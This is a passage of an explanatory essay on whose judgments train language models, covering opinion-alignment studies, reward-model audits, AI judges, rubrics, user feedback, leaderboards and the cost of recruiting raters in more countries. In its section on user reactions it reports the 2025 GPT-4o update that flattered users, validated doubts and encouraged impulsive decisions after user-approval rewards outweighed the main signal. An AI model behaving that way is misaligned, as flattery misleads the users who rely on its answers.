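This may help to explain a result in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *PRISM-X* invited back 530 participants from the PRISM project, in 52 countries, two years after the original ratings. Each participant chatted with four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. One version was trained on everybody's pooled PRISM ratings, and another had also learned a separate profile for each person. Participants preferred both to the ordinary Llama, but the personal version was only marginally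 better than the pooled one.

These participants therefore seem to have lost little from averaging. But they were all English speakers from Prolific, and their own ratings were in the pool. The experiment didn't include a model trained without one group's ratings, such as those from Africans, so it can't show what happens to people whose country is missing. Training on the ratings also made the models more flattering, wordier and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user.

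### Whose opinions do models resemble?

The first large studies gave models questions from opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 American poll questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Each model was scored on how closely its distribution of answers matched each group's, with 1 meaning an exact match.

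OpenAI's davinci, a base model trained only on existing text, scored 0.801 for similarity to Americans who earned less than $30,000 and 0.777 for similarity to those who earned $100,000 or more. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, the scores were 0.692 and 0.708. The tuned model was closer to the higher earners than to the lower earners, but it was further from both groups than davinci was.

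Part of the reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer. People within a group disagree, so a model that always gives the group's most common answer still represents it badly. For example, the tuned model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, higher than any large group of Democrats would give him.

OpenAI's tuned models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. Santurkar and colleagues noted a resemblance to InstructGPT's young, college-educated raters, but warned that this didn't show who had rated the commercial models, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Unlike OpenAI's tuned models, a feedback-tuned model from AI21 Labs stayed close to the base models' pattern. Every model matched people over 65 poorly, including base models that had never learned from a rater, so a shortage of older raters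 can't fully explain the mismatch.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with 2,556 questions from international surveys. They tested a model from Anthropic, where they worked. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of the human feedback had come from North Americans, but the researchers found that varying the amount of training on it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

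The model was closest to Americans but still not typical of them. About 31 per cent of both Americans and Russians considered sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, but the model chose that answer 0.8 per cent of the time. When asked how a Russian would answer, it chose it 73.9 per cent of the time. Asking the questions in Russian still produced answers closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

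*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after tuning to separate the effects of different training stages. On 245 survey questions, Llama 2's answers before tuning agreed with Nigerians' answers slightly more than with Americans', by 2.5 percentage points. The chat version's answers agreed more with Americans', by 3.5 points. The American lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and over China from 1.4 to 3.1. The differences between the US and Germany or Australia did not change significantly.

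The other three chat models showed similar trends, although their developers used GPT-4's judgments instead of human ones for the preference stage. Tuning can therefore make a model's opinions more American without any new human raters. People may still have influenced these models indirectly, since GPT-4 learned from human feedback.

### Dialects and languages

Tuning also helped some users more than others. Ryan and colleagues tested this with transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. Each model read the transcripts up to the correct guess and had to name the word. Before tuning, the models got about 5 to 8 per cent right, with little difference between American, Indian and Nigerian players.

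Training on example answers raised the accuracy of one version of Mistral, a French company's model, by 29.3 percentage points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Across the models in the study, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17. Preference tuning changed the results much less than the example answers did, so raters' choices probably weren't the main cause of the wider gap.

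The results for other languages were more encouraging. Tülu 2's developers meant to train an English assistant, but about 13 per cent of their example answers turned out to be in other languages. The model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested and at finding answers in a passage in six. In Bengali, however, all four chat models got worse at the second task. Only 71 of Tülu's examples were in Bengali, and having Bangladeshi raters compare English answers would not add any more.

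### Audits of reward models

Reward models learn directly from preference data, so their scores should show raters' influence more clearly than a chatbot's answers do. Several newer studies have therefore examined those scores.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on some of the same American poll questions. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which is almost the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues had found for OpenAI's tuned models. The models differed greatly in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across models.

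The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Elle turned each reward model's scores into percentages, so a model that scored all the answers about equally would look like an evenly divided population. The studies also used different models and training data. Whatever the reason for the conflict, it is too simple to say as a general rule that human feedback makes models liberal and educated.

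Another audit, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), found that leading open reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred answers with stereotypes about gender and occupations. In the models that avoided stereotypes most strongly, an irrelevant answer could score higher than a coherent but stereotyped one. Averaging the results partly cancelled out the opposing biases, so a single bias score could hide the differences that a comparison between countries would need to find.

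A bias in the reward model also doesn't necessarily reach the chatbot. Ryan and colleagues gave a reward model called Starling 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in 181 countries as answers. Its ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' views of foreign countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the chatbot trained on Starling's scores ranked countries much as its Mistral base model did. The researchers think questions like these hardly came up during training, so the reward model's scores couldn't change the answers.

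### The base model's influence

Reward models usually start as language models, so they carry biases from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

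The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, with identical data and settings. They measured how highly each model scored words about achievement, such as "success", compared with words about relationships, such as "friends". The gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start of training and took about 100,000 comparisons to largely disappear. With a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, a gap remained even after that many.

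Anthropic already had more comparisons than that in 2022, so large developers can probably overcome some of these inherited biases, though smaller projects may not. The experiment used fairly small models and one-word answers, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" isn't the same as an American opinion. But it does show that two developers could buy the same judgments from the same raters and end up with reward models that favour different values.

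The base model matters again in the last step of training. In theory, the result of that step is:

odds of A after training = odds of A before × exp(β × score gap)

The odds are the number of times the model writes A for each time it writes B. The number β is larger when the developer lets the model drift further from its starting point. Suppose that half the judgments come from group 2, so B scores higher and the gap is −0.20, but the base model writes A three times as often as B. With β at 1, the odds become 3 × 0.82 = 2.46, and the model still writes A 71 per cent of the time. With β at 10, it writes A only 29 per cent of the time. Group 2's preferred answer can therefore score higher in the reward model while the chatbot still mostly gives answer A.

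### Instructions and agreement

Guidelines can reduce the influence of raters' backgrounds before any training starts. Suppose the guidelines favour A, and raters follow them half the time and their own taste otherwise. Then 85 per cent of group 1 and 60 per cent of group 2 choose A. This halves the difference between the groups, and most raters now choose A however many of them come from group 2.

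Guidelines rarely favour one answer so plainly in practice, but OpenAI's instruction that "football" shouldn't mean American football is similar. Developers also write principles for models to follow directly. Anthropic used principles to encourage the model that Durmus and colleagues tested to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Its answers were still closest to American and other Western opinion, so written principles don't always override the rest of the training.

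Screening changes who judges. OpenAI selected contractors for InstructGPT partly because they agreed with its researchers. OpenAI didn't publish pass rates by nationality, so the ones here are invented. If each group supplies half of the applicants, and a test like this admits 60 per cent of group 1 but 20 per cent of group 2, group 2 makes up only 25 per cent of the judges. The score gap then moves from −0.20 to 0.30, so A wins instead of B. A test on obvious cases, such as whether a text contains a threat, might exclude very few people for their taste.

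Rules for discarding ratings have a different effect. With 20 per cent of judgments from group 2, 60 per cent of all choices favour A. If a developer asks three random raters about each pair and keeps only the unanimous verdicts, the share for A becomes:

0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 ≈ 77 per cent

This is higher than the 70 per cent in group 1 alone, so the rule has hidden group 2's preferences in the pooled data and exaggerated group 1's.

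Nvidia used a milder rule for HelpSteer3-Preference, which had more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues dropped only the most disputed pairs, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. They still published these pairs in the dataset, so other researchers could test the rule's effect.

When developers give more weight to raters who agree with others, they suppress minority views less than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. In the pooling example, weighting raters in proportion to their agreement would reduce group 2's share only from 20 to about 17 per cent. Strict screening or discarding could have a much larger effect.

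### Separate models for separate groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues came closest to isolating the raters' effect in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to judge answers to prompts about gender. Each rater scored five answers from a shared pool for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness.

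The researchers then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each side, and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings showed more than those trained on Black participants', by about five points in each case.

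The choice of raters changed the models, though not by much. Conservatives and Black participants had given the answers higher marks for emotional awareness than liberals and White participants had, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Generous ratings may have given the models less information about which answers were worse. The scores came from another model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time but could still favour some groups' idea of emotional awareness over others'.

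How the researchers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect. Training on every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 24 points compared with an untuned model. Using the majority vote for each answer reduced it by 16 points, and using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 4. The unanimous version probably did badly in part because raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers, which left little to train on. Having fewer labels doesn't explain why majority voting did worse than using every rating, because averaging the ratings also left one label per answer and reduced toxicity almost as much as using them all.

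Ali and colleagues didn't train separate American and German models, so their experiment doesn't directly show whether country differences reach the model. Comparing two rich Western countries would also have been a weak test. The experiment is useful here mainly as a design that others could reuse.

### The "delve" hypothesis

Word choice is a good place to look for annotators' influence, because guidelines are unlikely to cover whether an answer should use "intricate". In the spring of 2024, researchers noticed that "delve" and similar words had suddenly become much more common in scientific papers, apparently because people were writing with chatbots. That April, Alex Hern connected the style of AI English with cheap, outsourced labour in Africa in his technology newsletter for the Guardian. The hypothesis is that annotators rewarded words that are common in their own regional English.

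Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested part of this idea. They first had Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, using both the base model and a version with further training, including on preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's output and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The rate for the verb "underscore" was 4.3 in the base model's output and 124.9 in the tuned model's.

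Next, they generated thousands of short abstracts and chose 30 pairs. The abstracts in each pair had the same topic and a similar length, but one contained many more of the words that the tuned model favoured. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90 per cent from Africa and 10 per cent from Southeast Asia, and asked them which abstract they preferred. After excluding 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time.

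This is a very small preference, equal to a score gap of about 0.1. Juzek and Ward argue that training on huge numbers of comparisons can entrench slight preferences, which is plausible. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person supplied about 19. A second test allows for this, but appears to compare 52.4 per cent with zero instead of with 50. Its published figures imply:

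standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.016

(0.524 − 0.500) / 0.016 ≈ 1.5

A result 1.5 standard errors above an even split could easily be due to chance.

The result for "nuanced" also fits the hypothesis badly. The word had the largest increase of any in the tuned model, but when it appeared in the wordier abstract, participants chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have learned to recognise and dislike the word, as has happened with "delve". They hadn't planned this comparison, so it's only a hint.

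Even a clear preference wouldn't have shown that African English was responsible, because nobody in Britain or the United States judged the same pairs, and they might have made the same choices. The researchers had also removed abstracts containing 21 of the best-known AI words, including "delve", so the experiment doesn't test the word the hypothesis is named after. They also offer other explanations. Raters anywhere who skim an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Annotators also tend to be young, and most of these words were already becoming more popular before chatbots existed.

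The hypothesis is possible but unproven. To test it fairly, researchers would need to give the same pairs, with "delve" included, to people in Nigeria, the Philippines, Britain and the United States. They would also need to check whether Nigerians use these words more often, which Juzek and Ward say earlier research hasn't confirmed.

### Western answers from raters elsewhere

A model's answers can reflect Western opinions even if many of its raters live in Manila or Dhaka, because most of their work doesn't involve opinions. When a Filipino contractor picks the clearer of two summaries, that choice helps train the model to write clearer summaries. If a user later asks about immigration, the answer may be based on the model's original training text, much of which is in English, as seems to have happened with the Starling chatbot's ranking of countries.

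When a disputed subject does come up, the contractors have usually passed a test, follow someone else's guidelines, and may be trying to judge as an American customer would. They can also choose only between answers the model wrote, and both may reflect a secular outlook.

A model with mostly American raters could resemble Americans because of the raters, the English text it was trained on, or both. Whether a model's opinions match those common in its raters' country is therefore weak evidence about whether the raters influenced them.

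### An experiment that could settle it

Ali and colleagues' design would need only a few changes to compare raters from different countries. Researchers would start with one base model and a fixed set of prompts and answers. They would recruit raters in, say, the United States, the Philippines and Kenya, and verify that they lived there. All raters would get the same instructions and entry test, and judge the same pairs of answers. The researchers would then train one model per country, using equal numbers of judgments and identical settings.

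Two models can differ by chance, so the experiment also needs a baseline. The researchers could split the American raters at random and train a model on each half. If the models trained on Kenyan and American ratings differed no more than these two, the raters' country would have had no detectable effect. Repeating the experiment with a second base model and with looser guidelines would show how much the base model and guidelines matter compared with the raters' country.

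The test questions should include both everyday requests and disputed subjects, and people in all three countries should judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample would have to be large, because the results from Christian and colleagues suggest that with far fewer than 100,000 comparisons, the base model's tendencies could hide much of the raters' influence. At about five dollars per judgment, the price Lambert and Ustalov reported in 2023, 100,000 comparisons in each of the three countries would cost $1.5 million.

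A company that already knows where its raters live could run a cheaper experiment. It could delete one country's judgments, retrain the model, and compare it with a model retrained after deleting the same number of judgments at random.

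## How much do crowdworkers' judgments still count?

Crowdworkers still help train leading models, but the laboratories don't disclose how much of the training signal comes from them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists the same three jobs for crowdworkers as the company's May 2025 card: choosing preferred answers, evaluating safety and trying to make the model misbehave. Neither card gives numbers or countries.

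European Union law requires developers to summarize their training data, so OpenAI released its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026. It lists conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, material that three earlier GPT models generated, and data that OpenAI and its vendors created, partly with experienced professionals. The summary doesn't give each source's share of the data. It also covers all stages of training together, so readers can't tell which sources supplied judgments of answers and which supplied text to learn from. The official form for these summaries has no field for annotators' countries. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission limited the required detail to protect trade secrets.

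Chinese developers can be just as reticent. Nvidia's page on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, lists the labelling method for its training data as "Undisclosed".

The share of training signal that now comes from crowdworkers is therefore unknown. But labs and researchers have published enough to identify the main kinds of signal and whose judgments each reflects.

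### Automatic checks and scoring guides

Software can judge some answers without a rater, by comparing a mathematical result with a known solution or running tests on code. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer models, describes how DeepSeek used only such checks when it first trained R1 to reason. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at that stage because the language model might have learned to score well without answering well.

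Training used preference rewards only at the end, in a stage that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes as aligning the model with human preferences. Even then, DeepSeek-V3 rather than people made the choices behind the helpfulness reward. People still select the problems and write the tests for the automatic checks.

Many requests have no answer that software can check. For some of these, developers use a rubric, a scoring guide that lists the criteria for a good answer. A judging model decides which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training then depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

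Suppose a rubric for the nervous presenter gives 5 points for a practical suggestion, 3 for acknowledging the user's fear and 1 for brevity.

Warm answer: 5 + 3 + 0 = 8

Blunt answer: 5 + 0 + 1 = 6

If the rubric's author had given 3 points for brevity and 1 for acknowledging the fear, the blunt answer would have won 8 to 6. The author makes a choice that raters would otherwise make, and it applies to every answer the rubric scores.

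Experts write some of these rubrics. *RubricBench* (2026), a test of how well model-written rubrics match human ones, relied on nine expert annotators, including doctoral students in computer science and related fields. In other projects, a model writes the rubrics. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers gave a model a question and a reference answer, and asked it to write criteria and sort them into essential, important and optional ones, plus common pitfalls. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), it is an open question whether such rubrics are as informative as experts' own in professions where even the reference answer is disputed.

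The judge can also learn from other models' scores, which removes it further from people's judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), researchers had several leading models score the same answers, then trained a smaller judge to reproduce the median score for each criterion.

Human comparisons can also shape rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learned to write rubrics for long research reports. Its reward came mainly from human preferences, supplemented by AI quality scores. Rubrics from the versions trained on preferences alone matched people's preferred report about 65 per cent of the time. A rater's choice can therefore influence a model through a rubric, even if nobody trains a conventional reward model on that choice.

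| Signal | Whose judgments it carries | What limits the countries represented |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd comparisons | Raters and the people who write their instructions | Country lists, payment channels and identity checks |
| Automatic checks | People who choose the problems and write the tests | National taste matters little |
| Rubrics | Experts or models that write the criteria, and the judging model | Where experts work, and the judge's training data |
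| AI feedback | Authors of the principles, and people whose text or ratings trained the judge | Who writes the principles, and the judge's training data |
| User reactions | Users who choose to react | Product availability, actual use and privacy settings |

### AI feedback and written principles

With AI feedback, a model chooses between two answers, usually according to a written principle, and its choice is recorded as a preference, like a human rater's. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. At first, the method used AI judgments for harmlessness but still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

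When a model judges answers against written principles, whoever writes those principles gains influence. According to an older Anthropic privacy notice, the company based its principles partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that one instruction asked for the answer least likely to offend "a non-western audience". Nigerians and Vietnamese both belong to that audience but may find different things offensive, so the result depends on the judging model's estimate of what would offend them. The same paper found only one attempt to let the public help write such principles, and only US citizens were included.

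Anthropic now has a constitution describing the values the company wants Claude to have, and it uses post-training to try to make the model behave accordingly. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. On matters these documents address directly, such as whether a chatbot should volunteer political opinions, the people who wrote them probably have more influence than thousands of raters.

The judge model's own training also affects its judgments. If American raters taught an older model that good answers are long and cheerful, and that model now judges answers for its successor, the successor can learn the same preference after the raters have stopped working. MTurk closed in September 2026. Its workers' judgments could still have a faint influence on new Claude models this way, but outsiders have no way to check.

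A judge model can also retain values from pretraining, as Christian and colleagues found in the reward models they tested. Prompting may not correct this. Elle tried to steer reward models towards particular groups' preferences by changing the prompt, but found no evidence that this overcame the models' existing biases.

### Can AI judges replace raters from other countries?

AI judges can often apply a written standard, but they are less reliable at predicting what people in a particular country would object to. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) recruited five crowdworkers from each of 12 countries. Each participant read 31 short texts in English and decided whether the AI in them had shown a fault, such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. The texts covered 11 underlying questions. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one question, and some countries gave opposite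 verdicts on four. Majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than those elsewhere.

Gemini 3 Flash, which Ayad and colleagues chose as their judge, matched the local majority 67.7 per cent of the time. They found that AI judges' verdicts varied too little between countries.

Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because five people are a small sample. If 60 per cent of a country's people would call an answer stereotyping and 40 per cent wouldn't, most of a random group of five would reject the label about 32 per cent of the time. The AI judges also tended to agree most with people in countries where the participants agreed with one another. So part of the mismatch reflects disagreement within countries, which no single verdict could represent.

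Calling AI judges' taste American would be too simple. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five annotators from the United States and five from mainland China to rate 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture from 1 to 5. The questions concerned taste, which can differ between the two countries. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many Chinese people. Six models then rated the same images.

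For images of American subjects, the models' ratings differed by an average of 0.87 points from the American annotators' ratings and 1.10 from the Chinese annotators'. For Chinese subjects, they differed by 1.83 points from the American ratings but only 0.94 from the Chinese ones. The main reason was that the models rated leniently. They gave a 1 or a 2 in at most 16 per cent of cases, so their ratings tended to be closer to those of whichever group was more generous. Whether an American or a Chinese company had built the model made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

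These results are for pictures and could be different for chatbot answers. But a lenient judge would cause a similar problem with text. If people in one country find an answer offensive and people in another don't, a judge that rarely gives low marks will agree with the second group.

AI judges agree with human annotators more often when they have a clear rule. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two AI judges received a country's documented norm along with each answer, and agreed with human annotators about 86 per cent of the time on whether the answer followed it. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared human annotators with two American AI judges and one Chinese one on material from South Korea, Japan, Spain, Germany and the United States. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI judges scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on cultural sensitivity. All five countries are rich and have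 plenty of text online.

How well AI judges match people also depends on the language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), AI judges assessed whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation. They usually matched human annotators more than 85 per cent of the time, but did noticeably worse in Igbo, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria.

Using several models as judges may not add much variety. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' opinions resembled one another and poorly matched those of people in Bangladesh, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Myanmar. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, compared advice from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 with the World Values Survey. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualistic than local values, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria.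 For Japan, it was less individualistic than local values. Both papers studied models' own opinions and advice, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models would judge someone else's answer.

Surveys are another source of judgments. *PLURAL* (2026) describes a method for turning survey answers into synthetic preference data, which could let people influence a model without joining a platform. However, a survey answer is short, and turning it into two realistic replies can introduce assumptions the respondent never expressed.

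### Reactions from users

Users can influence a model by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its answers. In April 2025 these clicks contributed to a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

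The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an invented example of how that can happen, an honest answer scores 4 on the main signal and 3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 2 and 5.

| Weight of user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
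|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 |
| 60% | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 |

The flattering answer wins once user approval counts for more than half of the total, even though nobody has changed their mind about either answer.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It didn't disclose which countries the ratings came from.

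A company can collect reactions only where people can use its product. In 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its chatbot in mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which together have about a fifth of the world's population:

1,410 + 144 + 92 + 27 = 1,673 million people

1,673 million / 8,200 million ≈ 0.20, or 20 per cent

That is about 12 times the population under American embargoes, mainly because of China. Some people in these countries connect through VPNs, so their reactions may appear to come from elsewhere.

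In other respects the companies' country lists are much less restrictive than the platforms'. Prolific doesn't accept residents of Nigeria, Pakistan or Bangladesh, but people in all three countries could use both ChatGPT and Claude in 2025. Users there can still give an answer a thumbs-down, even if they can't get paid to compare answers.

Influence also depends on how much people use the product. In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, attributed about 22 per cent of use to the United States and 7 per cent to India. Relative to population, Americans used it roughly 13 times as much as Indians. A study by OpenAI and academic economists that month found that ChatGPT was growing especially fast in low- and middle-income countries. Neither company publishes users' ratings by country, and users who rate responses may differ from those who don't.

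Privacy settings and contracts narrow the group further. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic train on conversations users submit as feedback, even if they have opted out of training. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* doesn't cover data the company processes for business customers. An office worker who uses Claude through an employer may therefore have less influence than a student with a personal account.

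### Who votes on public leaderboards?

Public leaderboards collect comparisons mainly to evaluate models. The best known is LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry formula. Voters aren't paid, so they don't need a payment channel or the identity documents that crowdwork platforms require.

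It is unclear where the voters live. The founders' 2024 paper covered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users but didn't break down either by country. About 77 per cent of the conversations were in English and 5 per cent in Chinese, and no other language reached 2 per cent. The founders expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. The mix may have changed since. Language is also a poor guide to location, because someone in Mumbai may well write in English.

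With a mix like that, English can decide the overall ranking. Suppose a model wins 55 per cent of its English comparisons and 40 per cent of the others:

0.77 × 55 + 0.23 × 40 ≈ 52 per cent

The model wins overall but loses in the other languages combined. LMArena's rankings by language can show this, but a developer announcing a new model has good reason to cite the most favorable ranking.

Developers optimise for these votes. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on LMArena for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked about 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Singh and colleagues from the same month, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. LMArena disputed some of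 the paper's conclusions. The site had already begun adjusting scores for length and formatting in 2024, because voters may favour long answers with many headings and lists.

Developers can also optimise for an AI judge that stands in for the voters. The Arena-Hard benchmark uses prompts from LMArena's visitors but has an AI compare the answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds new criteria to a rubric during training. The method raised scores by up to 8 percentage points on a group of benchmarks that included Arena-Hard, compared with training on human-written rubrics alone. Visitors' interests affect the Arena-Hard scores through the prompts they wrote, not through their votes.

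### What crowdworkers can still influence

Crowdworkers probably have the most influence over qualities that have no correct answer, such as warmth, length, humour and formatting. They have little influence over the correctness of code or calculations. On politics and other subjects that a constitution or the Model Spec covers, they mostly help apply choices the developer has already made.

Most human comparisons may carry little information about values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined comments in which PRISM participants explained their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 per cent of the comments mentioned agreement with the participant's values, and most concerned general quality. A laboratory that replaced these raters with an AI judge might lose little on most answers. It would lose more on the few where values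 decided the choice, especially if the judge understated differences between countries.

Safety work also still depends partly on crowdworkers. Someone in Karachi may recognise an insult that an American developer and an AI judge would both miss.

Developers also need people to check the AI judges. Ayad and colleagues could see that the judges understated national differences only because they had hired raters in 12 countries. A laboratory that compares its judge only with American raters could miss this fault and then use the judge to score millions of answers.

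A small amount of local work can noticeably change a model. *CARE* (2025) describes 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with answers that people rated. Training on a small number of these ratings improved the cultural awareness of models from several families. A few thousand comparisons in Igbo might change a model's Igbo answers more than the same number in English would change its English answers, because the model has much less Igbo text to learn from and AI judges are weaker in Igbo.

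## Is the mix of annotators a constraint or a choice?

For a large laboratory, the mix of annotators is mostly a choice, though often nobody there has consciously made it. A laboratory that buys from its usual vendor gets whatever mix results from the vendor's country lists, payment channels and identity checks. These structures, rather than anyone's intention, usually determine whose judgments train a model. But they don't explain why the mix stays the same once a laboratory knows about it, because spending money or changing the rules would remove most of the barriers.

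### Which barriers could a laboratory remove?

An American laboratory has more control over some exclusions than others. It would need a government licence to get judgments from someone in Tehran, and a vendor that recruits and pays people in Lagos to get them from someone there. To include someone in Ohio who failed a test of agreement with the researchers, the laboratory would only need to change the test.

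| Barrier | Who sets it | What the laboratory could do |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes | US government | Apply for a licence |
| Limits on access to Americans' sensitive data | US government | Use invented prompts |
| Missing payment channels | Payment companies | Pay through a local partner |
| Country lists and over-compliance | Platforms and vendors | Change vendor, or pay for recruitment in the missing countries |
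| Unverifiable identity documents | Platforms and verification companies | Pay for checks by people who know the documents |
| Instructions only in English | Laboratories and vendors | Translate them and hire reviewers who read other languages |
| Recruiting in a single country | Laboratories | Recruit elsewhere |
| Tests of agreement with researchers | Laboratories | Limit them to tasks with a right answer |
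| Discarding disputed ratings | Laboratories | Keep them |

The embargoes are the only one of these barriers that a laboratory cannot lawfully get around, and they cover less than 2 per cent of the world's population. China is the largest uncertain case. Even if the laboratory used invented prompts, it would need a vendor willing to work there, and Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad might apply.

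Some of the other barriers are fairly cheap to remove. At Appen's published rates, sending $20 to each of 100 Kenyan bank accounts costs about $250 in fees. At the same rates, one payment of $2,000 to a Kenyan partner would cost about $30:

100 × ($2.22 + 1.38% of $20) ≈ $250

$2.22 + 1.38% of $2,000 ≈ $30

The partner would still have to pay the 100 raters, but by domestic transfer.

The judgments needn't be expensive either. At about five dollars each, 1,000 judgments from each of 50 countries would cost $250,000, half the price Lambert's textbook gives for a small order of preference data. If recruiting in unfamiliar countries tripled the price, the total would be only $750,000.

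There is still a good case for calling the mix a constraint. No single person decides to exclude Nigerians, and no compliance officer, payment company or researcher on a six-week deadline could change the result alone. When a large vendor leaves a country, experienced annotators find other work, so the next buyer has to start again. Small buyers have even less power. A university team with $5,000 can afford about 1,000 judgments, and no vendor will open a Nigerian operation for an order that small.

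Some laboratories have selected raters by where they live, which supports calling the mix of annotators a choice. Anthropic limited its MTurk recruitment to US residents in 2022 after some spot-checks, and DeepMind used only UK residents. Nvidia obtained judgments from 77 countries and regions through two vendors. Ziems and colleagues argue that people with a stake in language models often stay passive when values conflict, which in effect endorses the status quo. On that view, a laboratory that renews its contract with a vendor that has no Nigerian raters is deciding to leave Nigerians out, even if nobody mentions them.

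Whether the mix of annotators is a constraint or a choice depends mainly on the buyer. The university team is constrained, but a company that orders hundreds of thousands of comparisons can ask for a different mix, and vendors have good reason to supply it.

### Projects that recruited more widely

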